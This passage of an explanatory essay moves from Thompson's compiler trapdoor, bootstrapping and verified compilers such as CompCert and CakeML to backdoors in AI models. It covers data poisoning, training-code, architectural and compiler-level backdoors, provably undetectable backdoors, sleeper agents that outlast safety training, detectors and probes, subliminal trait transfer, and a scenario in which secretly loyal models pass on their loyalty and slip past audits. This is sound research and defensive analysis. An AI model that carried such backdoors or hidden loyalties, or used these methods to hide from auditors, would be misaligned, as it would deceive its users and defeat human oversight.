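When Guix announced the full chain, its builds relied on a 25 MiB copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, as well as the 357-byte seed. Guile ran the first steps, and an altered copy could change their results. Zakaria (2026) met a similar problem after building a C++ toolchain from the hex0 seed with Bazel, a build tool from Google. Bazel runs some steps through a shell already on the machine, so bash had to count as part of the seed.

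The live-bootstrap project, begun by Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux (2021), avoids the large helper programs. In the list of steps by Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), the project starts with hex0 and a second tiny program that runs scripts, and uses these two programs to rebuild themselves.

These programs normally run on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every file they read and write. An altered kernel could therefore replace their output. To address this, Rick Masters wrote builder-hex0, a very small operating system, also written in hexadecimal digits, that does just enough to run the early stages. On 32-bit PCs, live-bootstrap can start on builder-hex0, build a simple kernel called Fiwix with the Tiny C Compiler, and later build Linux. A newer project called shpack apparently gets from a few hundred bytes to a basic Linux system in two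 and a half minutes. However, a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) thought it would still need a running kernel.

builder-hex0 relies on what lies below the kernel, namely the firmware that starts the computer and the processor with its microcode. An attacker who controlled them could in principle recognise the early stages of the chain and interfere with them. Running the chain on computers from different makers and comparing the results would make this harder, much as changing the processor does in DDC.

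People also have to read the source code. The first few programs are short enough for one person to study, but GCC has millions of lines, and few people have a reason to read its old versions. If an attacker hid malicious code in any source along the chain, as Jia Tan did in xz's release archives, every rebuild would include it. Reviewers read the files on ordinary computers, so an altered text editor could hide a suspicious line from them. They can reduce this risk by checking the files on several unrelated systems.

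### What a proof about a compiler covers

A proof could replace some of that reading if it applies to the program people run. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) also concludes from Thompson's attack that people need to be able to trust the compiler's executable. The two best-known verified compilers, CompCert and CakeML, differ in whether their proofs cover the executable.

CompCert is a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, mainly at the French research institute Inria. Its main theorem is, roughly, that if a source program never does anything the C language leaves undefined, and CompCert compiles it, then every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program allows. "Behaviour" means what an outside observer could see, such as the program's input and output and whether it stops.

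CompCert's correctness theorem would rule out Thompson's backdoor. A login program's source accepts "codenih" only if it is the user's password, so a compiled version that always accepted it would behave in a way the source does not. Because the theorem covers every program, nobody has to search CompCert's translation steps for triggers.

The proof also seems to prevent ordinary bugs. In their 2011 study of compiler bugs, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler whose latest version produced no wrong code. The faults they found in earlier versions were in parts the proof did not cover.

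However, the theorem is about CompCert's source code, written in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Coq translates this source into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable. A trapdoor in that OCaml compiler could alter CompCert's executable while the theorem about its source remained true. Goerigk demonstrated this gap with his corrupted Lisp compiler. The proof also doesn't cover the ordinary assembler and linker that process CompCert's output. So CompCert alone does not stop a self-reproducing trapdoor, although the rebuilt OCaml compiler described above would remove one likely source.

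CakeML closes most of this gap. It is a compiler for a version of the language ML, and Kumar, Myreen, Norrish and Owens presented it in 2014. They compiled the compiler inside a proof assistant called HOL4:

1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function, `compile`, and proved that it translates programs correctly.
2. A tool turned this function into a program P in CakeML's own language, and produced a proof that P computes the same function.
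3. HOL4 worked out the value of `compile(P)` by logical steps. The result was a theorem that `compile(P)` equals M, a particular sequence of machine instructions.
4. From these theorems, HOL4 derived that M itself carries out the function `compile`.

The last theorem is about the machine code. No existing ML compiler translated P, so no parent compiler could pass on a trapdoor in the usual way.

The theorem still depends on several assumptions. An ordinary ML compiler built the HOL4 executable, and a trapdoor in that compiler could make HOL4 accept a false step or save different instructions from those in the theorem. The attacker would have to target HOL4 specifically, and a defender could look for the trapdoor by running HOL4 on another ML system and comparing the saved files. In ordinary use, CakeML programs also rely on two tools that the proof does not cover, an existing C compiler,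 which builds a small piece of code that lets them read and write files, and a linker, which joins the parts.

The proof also holds only if the processor executes instructions as the proof describes them. In 2019 Lööw and colleagues ran CakeML on a simple processor of their own, whose design they had proved correct. Their proof did not cover the tools that turn a design into a physical circuit, or the circuit itself.

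Finally, somebody has to check the definitions that the theorem relies on. A mistake in the formal definition of the language, or of a correct translation, would leave the proof valid but less useful than it seems. These definitions are much shorter than an industrial compiler and change less often, so reading them is more realistic. But people can prove a compiler correct only because they can define exactly what a correct translation is.

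## Backdoors in trained models

Training, the process that produces an AI model, has no comparable definition of a correct result. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with an input. Its developers collect examples and write a training program that sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them many times until the model's outputs fit the examples well. People can run and copy the finished weights, but reading them reveals even less than reading an executable.

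### How far the comparison with compiling goes

For a trained model, the training data, training code and random seed correspond to source code, training corresponds to compiling, and the weights correspond to the executable. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, including the starting weights. The training code also defines the model's architecture, the fixed calculations that use the weights.

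A user who has only the weights is in much the same position as a user who has only an executable. Either can try thousands of inputs without hitting a secret trigger. A user who also has the training data, code and seed could in principle retrain the model to check whether the weights came from them.

The comparison fails when the user asks whether the weights do what their source specifies. The source of a login program specifies what happens for every possible password, so it determines whether an executable corresponds to it. A collection of labelled photos gives the right answer only for those photos, and many different models could label them equally well but disagree about a new photo.

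In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) base their definition of a backdoor on this freedom to choose among models. An attacker deliberately picks a model that is accurate enough on typical inputs but misbehaves on particular ones. That model can pass any test of average accuracy, and nobody can tell from the data that it was the wrong choice.

"The model corresponds to its source" could mean that the stated data, code and seed produced the weights, or that the model does what its developers intended. A model with a backdoor can still have been produced from the stated data, code and seed, if the backdoor came from the data. Nobody can completely check whether a model does what its developers intended, because they don't write down their intentions for every input.

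### In the training data

Language models learn mostly from public web pages, which almost anyone can write. An attacker can therefore try to plant a backdoor by publishing suitable text, a method called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), using a standard 20 tokens (pieces of words) of data per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase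 immediately followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, while 100 were not. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

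These results make poisoning look easier than people had thought, but producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A poisoned document corresponds to malicious source code in a compiler. It stays in the data, where a reviewer could find it, but reading 260 billion tokens at 300 a minute without a break would take more than 1,600 years. Software can search much faster and should find gibberish easily. However, Souly and colleagues cite another 2025 method that teaches a model to respond in a certain way to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the data, so searching for suspicious text may not be enough.

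### In the training code and the architecture

An attacker can leave the training data clean and plant a backdoor by changing the training code instead. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the code that calculates the loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. The altered code created poisoned examples in memory during training, and the attacker never needed to see the data or the finished model.

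They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photos in 1,000 categories. The model's accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, but a pattern of nine pixels made it label 99% of photos as "hen". In another test, a model that counted faces could also identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when the attacker switched off one pixel.

Unlike Thompson's alteration, the altered loss calculation stays in the source code of the training software, so a careful reviewer could find it. Automated tests in 2020 would probably have missed it, because the tests in three popular training libraries checked the shape of the loss and not its value.

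A backdoor can survive even if a defender discards a model's weights and trains the same architecture on other data. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) by adding a connection from the input photo to a late stage of the calculation. The connection adds almost nothing for an ordinary photo, but large numbers if a small checkerboard appears in the corner. It has no weights of its own, so replacing the model's weights does not remove it.

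In their test, the attacker trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The defender then reset all the weights and retrained the models on faces. Two earlier kinds of backdoor, which are stored in the weights, disappeared. The architectural backdoor remained, and the checkerboard still reduced the model's accuracy to chance, about an eighth of its normal level.

The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the defender's new weights are unknown in advance. The extra connection is also visible in the model's code, though it is unclear how reliably people or tools would notice it. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for malicious structures of this kind.

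### In the compiler that prepares a model for a chip

The closest parallel to Thompson's attack comes after training, when a deep-learning compiler translates the finished model into instructions for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea from Thompson's lecture to TVM, a widely used deep-learning compiler. The altered TVM adds a trigger detector to a model as it compiles it. When the detector fires, the compiled model gives the answer the attacker chose. The backdoor is absent from the data, the training code, the architecture and the original weights.

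The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Testers would be very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. The image trigger is one of 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. The text trigger is one of only about 4.8 million, but it does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

Clifford and colleagues also turned a compiled language model back into readable code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that a defender could find the backdoor with prior knowledge of the attack, but in general could not.

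ImpNet is not self-reproducing, because TVM compiles models, not compilers. Rebuilding TVM from clean source with clean tools would remove the alteration, and diverse double-compiling could check a TVM executable against its source. Clifford and colleagues considered compiling each layer of the model with a different compiler, but advised against it. One infected compiler could still do harm, and every additional compiler would give attackers another target. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem because it uses the extra compiler only for comparison.

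Compiling the same model with two deep-learning compilers and comparing the results would be much less useful, because honest compilers produce different results. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared models before and after compilation with three compilers. On 100 random inputs, each compiled model chose the same labels as the original, but the numbers used to choose those labels always differed slightly, by about a millionth at most. Compilers change the order of calculations to save time, and because computers round decimal numbers, (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c).

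Chen and colleagues then built models that exploit these tiny differences. The trigger has no effect until an official, unmodified compiler compiles the model, which then obeys the trigger every time. In tests on six models, four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the uncompiled versions. The attack resembles the 2015 backdoor in `sudo` that relied on a compiler bug, but here there may be no bug to fix, because the rounding differences are a normal result of making a model faster. Testers should therefore examine the compiled model as well as the original.

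The team also studied 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found "natural triggers" in 31. Nobody had planted these triggers. The search began with inputs for which a model's two best answers were almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference could change the result.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" mathematically, whereas researchers often call a backdoor undetectable because the available tools miss it. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details.

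Under this definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing whether a given model came from an honest training procedure or from one that plants the backdoor. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm is allowed to see. In the black-box case it can only try inputs and look at the outputs, while in the white-box case it also sees the weights, architecture and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because an algorithm with full access can also do everything a black-box algorithm can.

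Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The company that trains the model adds a signature check to it, and any input that contains a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. The method assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who has the weights cannot find an input that sets off the backdoor, but they may well notice that the model contains a signature check.

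They achieved white-box undetectability only for much simpler models. One type, based on random Fourier features, answers yes or no according to the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution built around a secret key. Adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the special distribution from an ordinary one is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

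The attacker runs the correct code on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the bank demanded proof that the company had trained the model as agreed, the proof would also have to cover those numbers. A patient enough reader of ordinary source code can in principle find the malicious lines, but a reader who has every random number can still have no efficient way to recognise that someone chose them maliciously.

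Later work extended these results to more realistic models:

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Answers only | Reversing one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer | Everything | Lattice problems |
| Random ReLU networks (2022) | One hidden layer | Everything | Finding a planted group in a random network |
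| Sparse Backdoor (2026) | Pre-trained image classifiers | All weights | Detecting a sparse pattern in random data |
| Random first layer (2026) | Deep networks with certain limits | Everything | Nothing, for hiding the backdoor |

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes Sparse Backdoor, which succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but lowered the models' accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The paper's proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise. Anyone with the original weights could therefore see that somebody had changed them, but not whether the change was malicious.

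*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents the random-first-layer construction. Models with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would give a tester little advantage in telling them apart. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also less versatile than the one in the loan example, because it only lets its owner find, for any input, a quite different input that produces almost the same output.

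Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than those made with the key, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

The results for language models are further from practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor by Draguns and colleagues that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights, but that is not fully undetectable to a tester who has them. Another construction covers language models by scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can analyse them, a technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far too inefficient for practical use.

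An attacker who can only poison the data has less room to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels cannot install a rule for recognising triggers that is easy for the attacker to plant but infeasible for the defender to reconstruct. The argument is short:

1. If training installs the rule from labelled examples, then that training is a method for learning the rule.
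2. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too.
3. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training cannot install it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But in practice, the defender may have no examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Also, the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

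### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs even if nobody can see them. Their method puts the suspect model inside a procedure that never relies on the model's answer to the particular input an attacker might have chosen.

They illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (going back to 0 after n − 1) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. The defender repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon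 becomes almost certain to be right.

This works because the answers to different additions are related in a known way. For the same reason, the method can clean a model if the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need access to the weights. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input and computes the answer from the model's outputs.

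The guarantee depends on the task having such a structure, and nobody has shown that recognising photos or writing text has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also explain that a simpler method, averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, does not stop a determined attacker, who can corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs too.

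### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The further training that developers usually give a language model to make it safe and helpful may not remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in use, and the planted behaviour outlasted safety training. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the instructions a model receives. Souly and colleagues add that the behaviour was more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team had not planted it during the first stage of training, when models learn from web text.

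Other studies had more success. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning weakened a backdoor that made a model write out a planted key of up to 100 characters. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In tests described by *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a specialised form of training improved backdoor removal even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

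An attacker who controls a network's weights can prepare it to resist further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. Further training is still worth doing, but a developer cannot assume that it has removed a backdoor.

### How well detection works

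Current tools can find many simple backdoors in small and medium-sized language models. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well when the planted behaviour varied, recovering a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code.

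The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show that the scanner would work on the largest models. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

A defender may be able to use a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, to catch a backdoor in action without knowing its trigger. In tests on sleeper-agent models, probes reportedly gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to a normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though researchers built them from examples without the trigger. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker might design one whose internal activity looks more normal.

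Partial clues can help too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that suggests prompts similar to the trigger. For a sleeper agent based on Llama-2-7B, whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", the top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would know what subject to investigate but would still have to work out the exact trigger.

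*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary and can put part of the trigger phrase first. It needs no training data and no collection of known backdoored models. However, an attacker who knew which weights the method examined could keep the evidence out of them, and the method then failed on all 16 models tested. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models for which the researchers reported this. Another attacker trained models to get past the method and also succeeded, although rankings based on some individual parts of those models' weights still put the trigger first. A better way of combining the rankings might catch these models, but attackers could then train against that too.

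## Hidden behaviour passed from one model to the next, and checks by retraining

A backdoor that survives further training is still in only one model. Thompson's trapdoor copied itself into new compilers because the old compiler built each new one. An AI model contributes to its successor less directly. A training program sets the new model's weights, but existing models now supply much of what goes into the training.

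Models write training data for other models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all used distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Models also grade other models' answers during training and write a growing share of code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

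Experiments have shown that hidden traits can pass from one model to another through training data and grades. Whether a model could hide something in training code for its successor is still a matter of argument.

### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

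1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a copy of the original model, which never sees the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

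The student now names cats more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in Cloud's experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the answers. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning, and they included harmful behaviour as well as favourite animals. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download, Cloud's team found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

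Someone reading the numbers would find nothing wrong, as would someone reading the clean source of Thompson's compiler. That source did not contain the trapdoor, which was in the executable. But the student gets only the numbers from the teacher, so the numbers must carry the preference in a form that people cannot read.

### Why a shared starting model matters

In Cloud's experiments, the trait passed to the student only if the teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behaved very similarly. The team also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step on a task. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task.

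*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) outlines the core of the argument, which needs only a few lines:

1. Let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly from θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.
2. To reduce this difference, training shifts the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
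3. Multiplying this shift by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction. The result is ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals η‖JΔ‖². A squared length cannot be negative.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the two models show no difference on the inputs (JΔ = 0). The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the data, but it does depend on the shared start, because J and Δ are both measured from θ₀. A student that started elsewhere would have a different J, and the result could be negative.

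The theorem covers less than the experiments. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single training step from the shared weights, while real training takes many. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a large effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how training on numbers can pass a liking for owls from one model to another. They found that an instruction to love owls shifts the first model's internal activity in roughly one direction, whatever the task. The shift makes the model name owls and, through connections specific to that model, changes which numbers it picks. A student model can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the liking for owls.

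Their tests support this. Applying the student's shift to an untrained model gave it the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed over half of the effect. The account also explains why traits rarely pass between different models. Shifts taken from OLMo, another downloadable model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, presumably because the two models connect owls to numbers differently.

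### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect grew with the size of the add-on up to a point, then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. With Qwen's standard instructions before every training example and test question, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When they left the instructions out of the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with add-ons of this kind.

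If this holds generally, a company that trains all of a model's weights faces less risk. But Cloud's most reliable results came through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not publish its method, so those results may not depend on the same conditions.

Other researchers have found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters checked that the meaning had not changed. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the teacher's preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Removing every favourable mention of dolphins would not have prevented this.

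A grader can also pass a trait to a student model through its scores. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a grader that preferred a particular animal scored them. The student never saw the grader's text. For each run, Kim and Choi trained a second student with a grader that preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from the other effects of training. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, text and animals, the student moved towards its own grader's animal more than chance would explain.

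The effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of a shift that changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the students' choices hardly changed. The graders also scored each text by the probability they assigned to it, and a grader that writes out a judgement might pass on more or less. When the graders preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

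### Ten generations of owls

Thompson's trapdoor could survive any number of rebuilds. To see how long a trait lasts, Vo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy write numbers to train the next, and continued for ten generations. They ran three such chains.

The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers. The preference faded more slowly in later generations, but ten generations were too few to show whether it would disappear. The rates may also be higher than usual, because Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because their teachers' answers mostly passed the filter.

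This is a weak kind of self-reproduction, because the owl preference became less common, whereas Cox's altered Unix compiler copied itself exactly and could have kept doing so.

A test could also miss the behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the first teachers' direction on every question. A tester who left out the instructions would have found nothing wrong with any of the three models. Measuring the internal shift required the original teachers, which an outside tester might not have.

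### Whether backdoors survive distillation

A backdoor with a trigger should be harder to pass on than a general preference, because the teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Mansurov and colleagues tested this with teachers that refused 99% or 100% of requests containing a trigger. Students trained on text the teachers had written refused at most 3% of such requests.

The result was very different when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this form of distillation, the student is trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, not only on the token it chose. With ordinary text prompts, the students refused between 19% and 85.5% of requests with the trigger, although their training included no example of the backdoor. These figures are for a trigger designed to survive distillation, which transferred best of the four tested. De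 Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. Ordinary backdoors worked in the students less than 6% of the time, while those designed to survive distillation worked up to about 60% of the time.

Knowledge passed from teacher to student more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and the students improved on it even when trained only on number sequences. The evidence from GPQA is weak, though. In a control with the smallest student, a teacher not trained on GPQA produced more than half of the gain, and the remaining difference was three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, the same student scored 56.3% with the trained teacher and 47.4% with the untrained one.

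A student model with its teacher's backdoor may not have learned it from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger at the end of 150 of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation. In two of three model families, students learned the backdoor almost as well from the poisoned examples alone as they did with a teacher. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor did not pass to the student in any family.

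A simple backdoor therefore passes to the next model only if something puts its trigger into that model's training data. Thompson's compiler had a second payload that did a similar job. A model could in principle have one too, inserting triggered examples whenever it wrote training data, but this is speculation. The examples would be visible in the data, whereas Thompson's compiler made its additions only in memory.

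### Loyalties that models might pass on deliberately

In these experiments the teacher did not have to try to pass anything on. Some researchers worry about a model that would. A secretly loyal model serves a particular person or organisation without its users or auditors knowing. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that such a loyalty could spread from a company's internal systems to a country's armed forces. The argument has five parts:

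1. Somebody, most likely an executive at a leading AI company, gives a model a secret loyalty.
2. AI systems take over AI research and development, and few people watch what they do.
3. The loyal systems make the next generation loyal too.
4. Auditors do not detect the loyalty in any generation.
5. Governments and armed forces come to rely on the later systems.

Some evidence suggests that people can plant limited loyalties in models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), a summary of a paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour someone under particular conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Direct questions never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for.

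Forethought has in mind a more capable system that can work out for itself how to serve its owner in new situations. Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone could build one with current methods. They also mention that in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The case shows what hidden favouritism might look like, but xAI said the behaviour was unintended, so it is not evidence of a planted loyalty.

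Critics often object to the argument's timing. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, because that model was not capable enough. Banerjee and Aarne likewise wrote that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf. These objections weaken as models improve. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, expects the danger to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

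The step from one generation to the next most resembles Thompson's attack, and it is a conjecture. Forethought expects this step to be much easier than planting the first loyalty. Other models might notice and object at first, but once loyal systems work throughout a company, they can help pass the loyalty on. Forethought concedes that people overseeing the work could still catch the loyal systems. Kwon and colleagues say more research is needed on whether subliminal learning can carry a goal-directed loyalty, as opposed to a simple preference.

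A loyal model might be less fragile than a compiler trapdoor, because a capable model could recognise its successor's training code however people rewrote it. But a reviewer could still read any malicious training code. If the model passed on its loyalty through training data instead, the loyalty might weaken as the owl preference did. No published work appears to have tested either possibility with a real loyalty.

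The argument is probably weakest on detection, because the loyalty has to escape notice every time. Suppose each generation's audit had a 20% chance of finding it. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one audit succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This assumes the audits are independent, but a company that repeated the same audit would tend to miss the same things. Forethought adds that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company, or no access to its training data. Loyal models might even help run the audits. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content.

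Kwon and colleagues write that leading AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks. If the earlier parts of the argument hold, this makes the last part more plausible than it was in 2025.

### Repeating a training run exactly

A developer who says that certain data and code produced a model could let others check the claim by retraining the model. The equivalent check for a compiler is simple once the build is deterministic. Training is harder to repeat because different types of GPU, the chips that do most of the calculation, can round the same sums differently, and these differences build up over many training steps.

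In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at regular points during training. A checker repeats some of the stretches in between and accepts small differences from the saved weights. Repeating only some stretches saves money, but an attacker may be able to hide a change within the permitted difference, or in a stretch that nobody repeats. If the checker picks 5% of the stretches at random and the attacker has tampered with only one, the check misses it 95% of the time.

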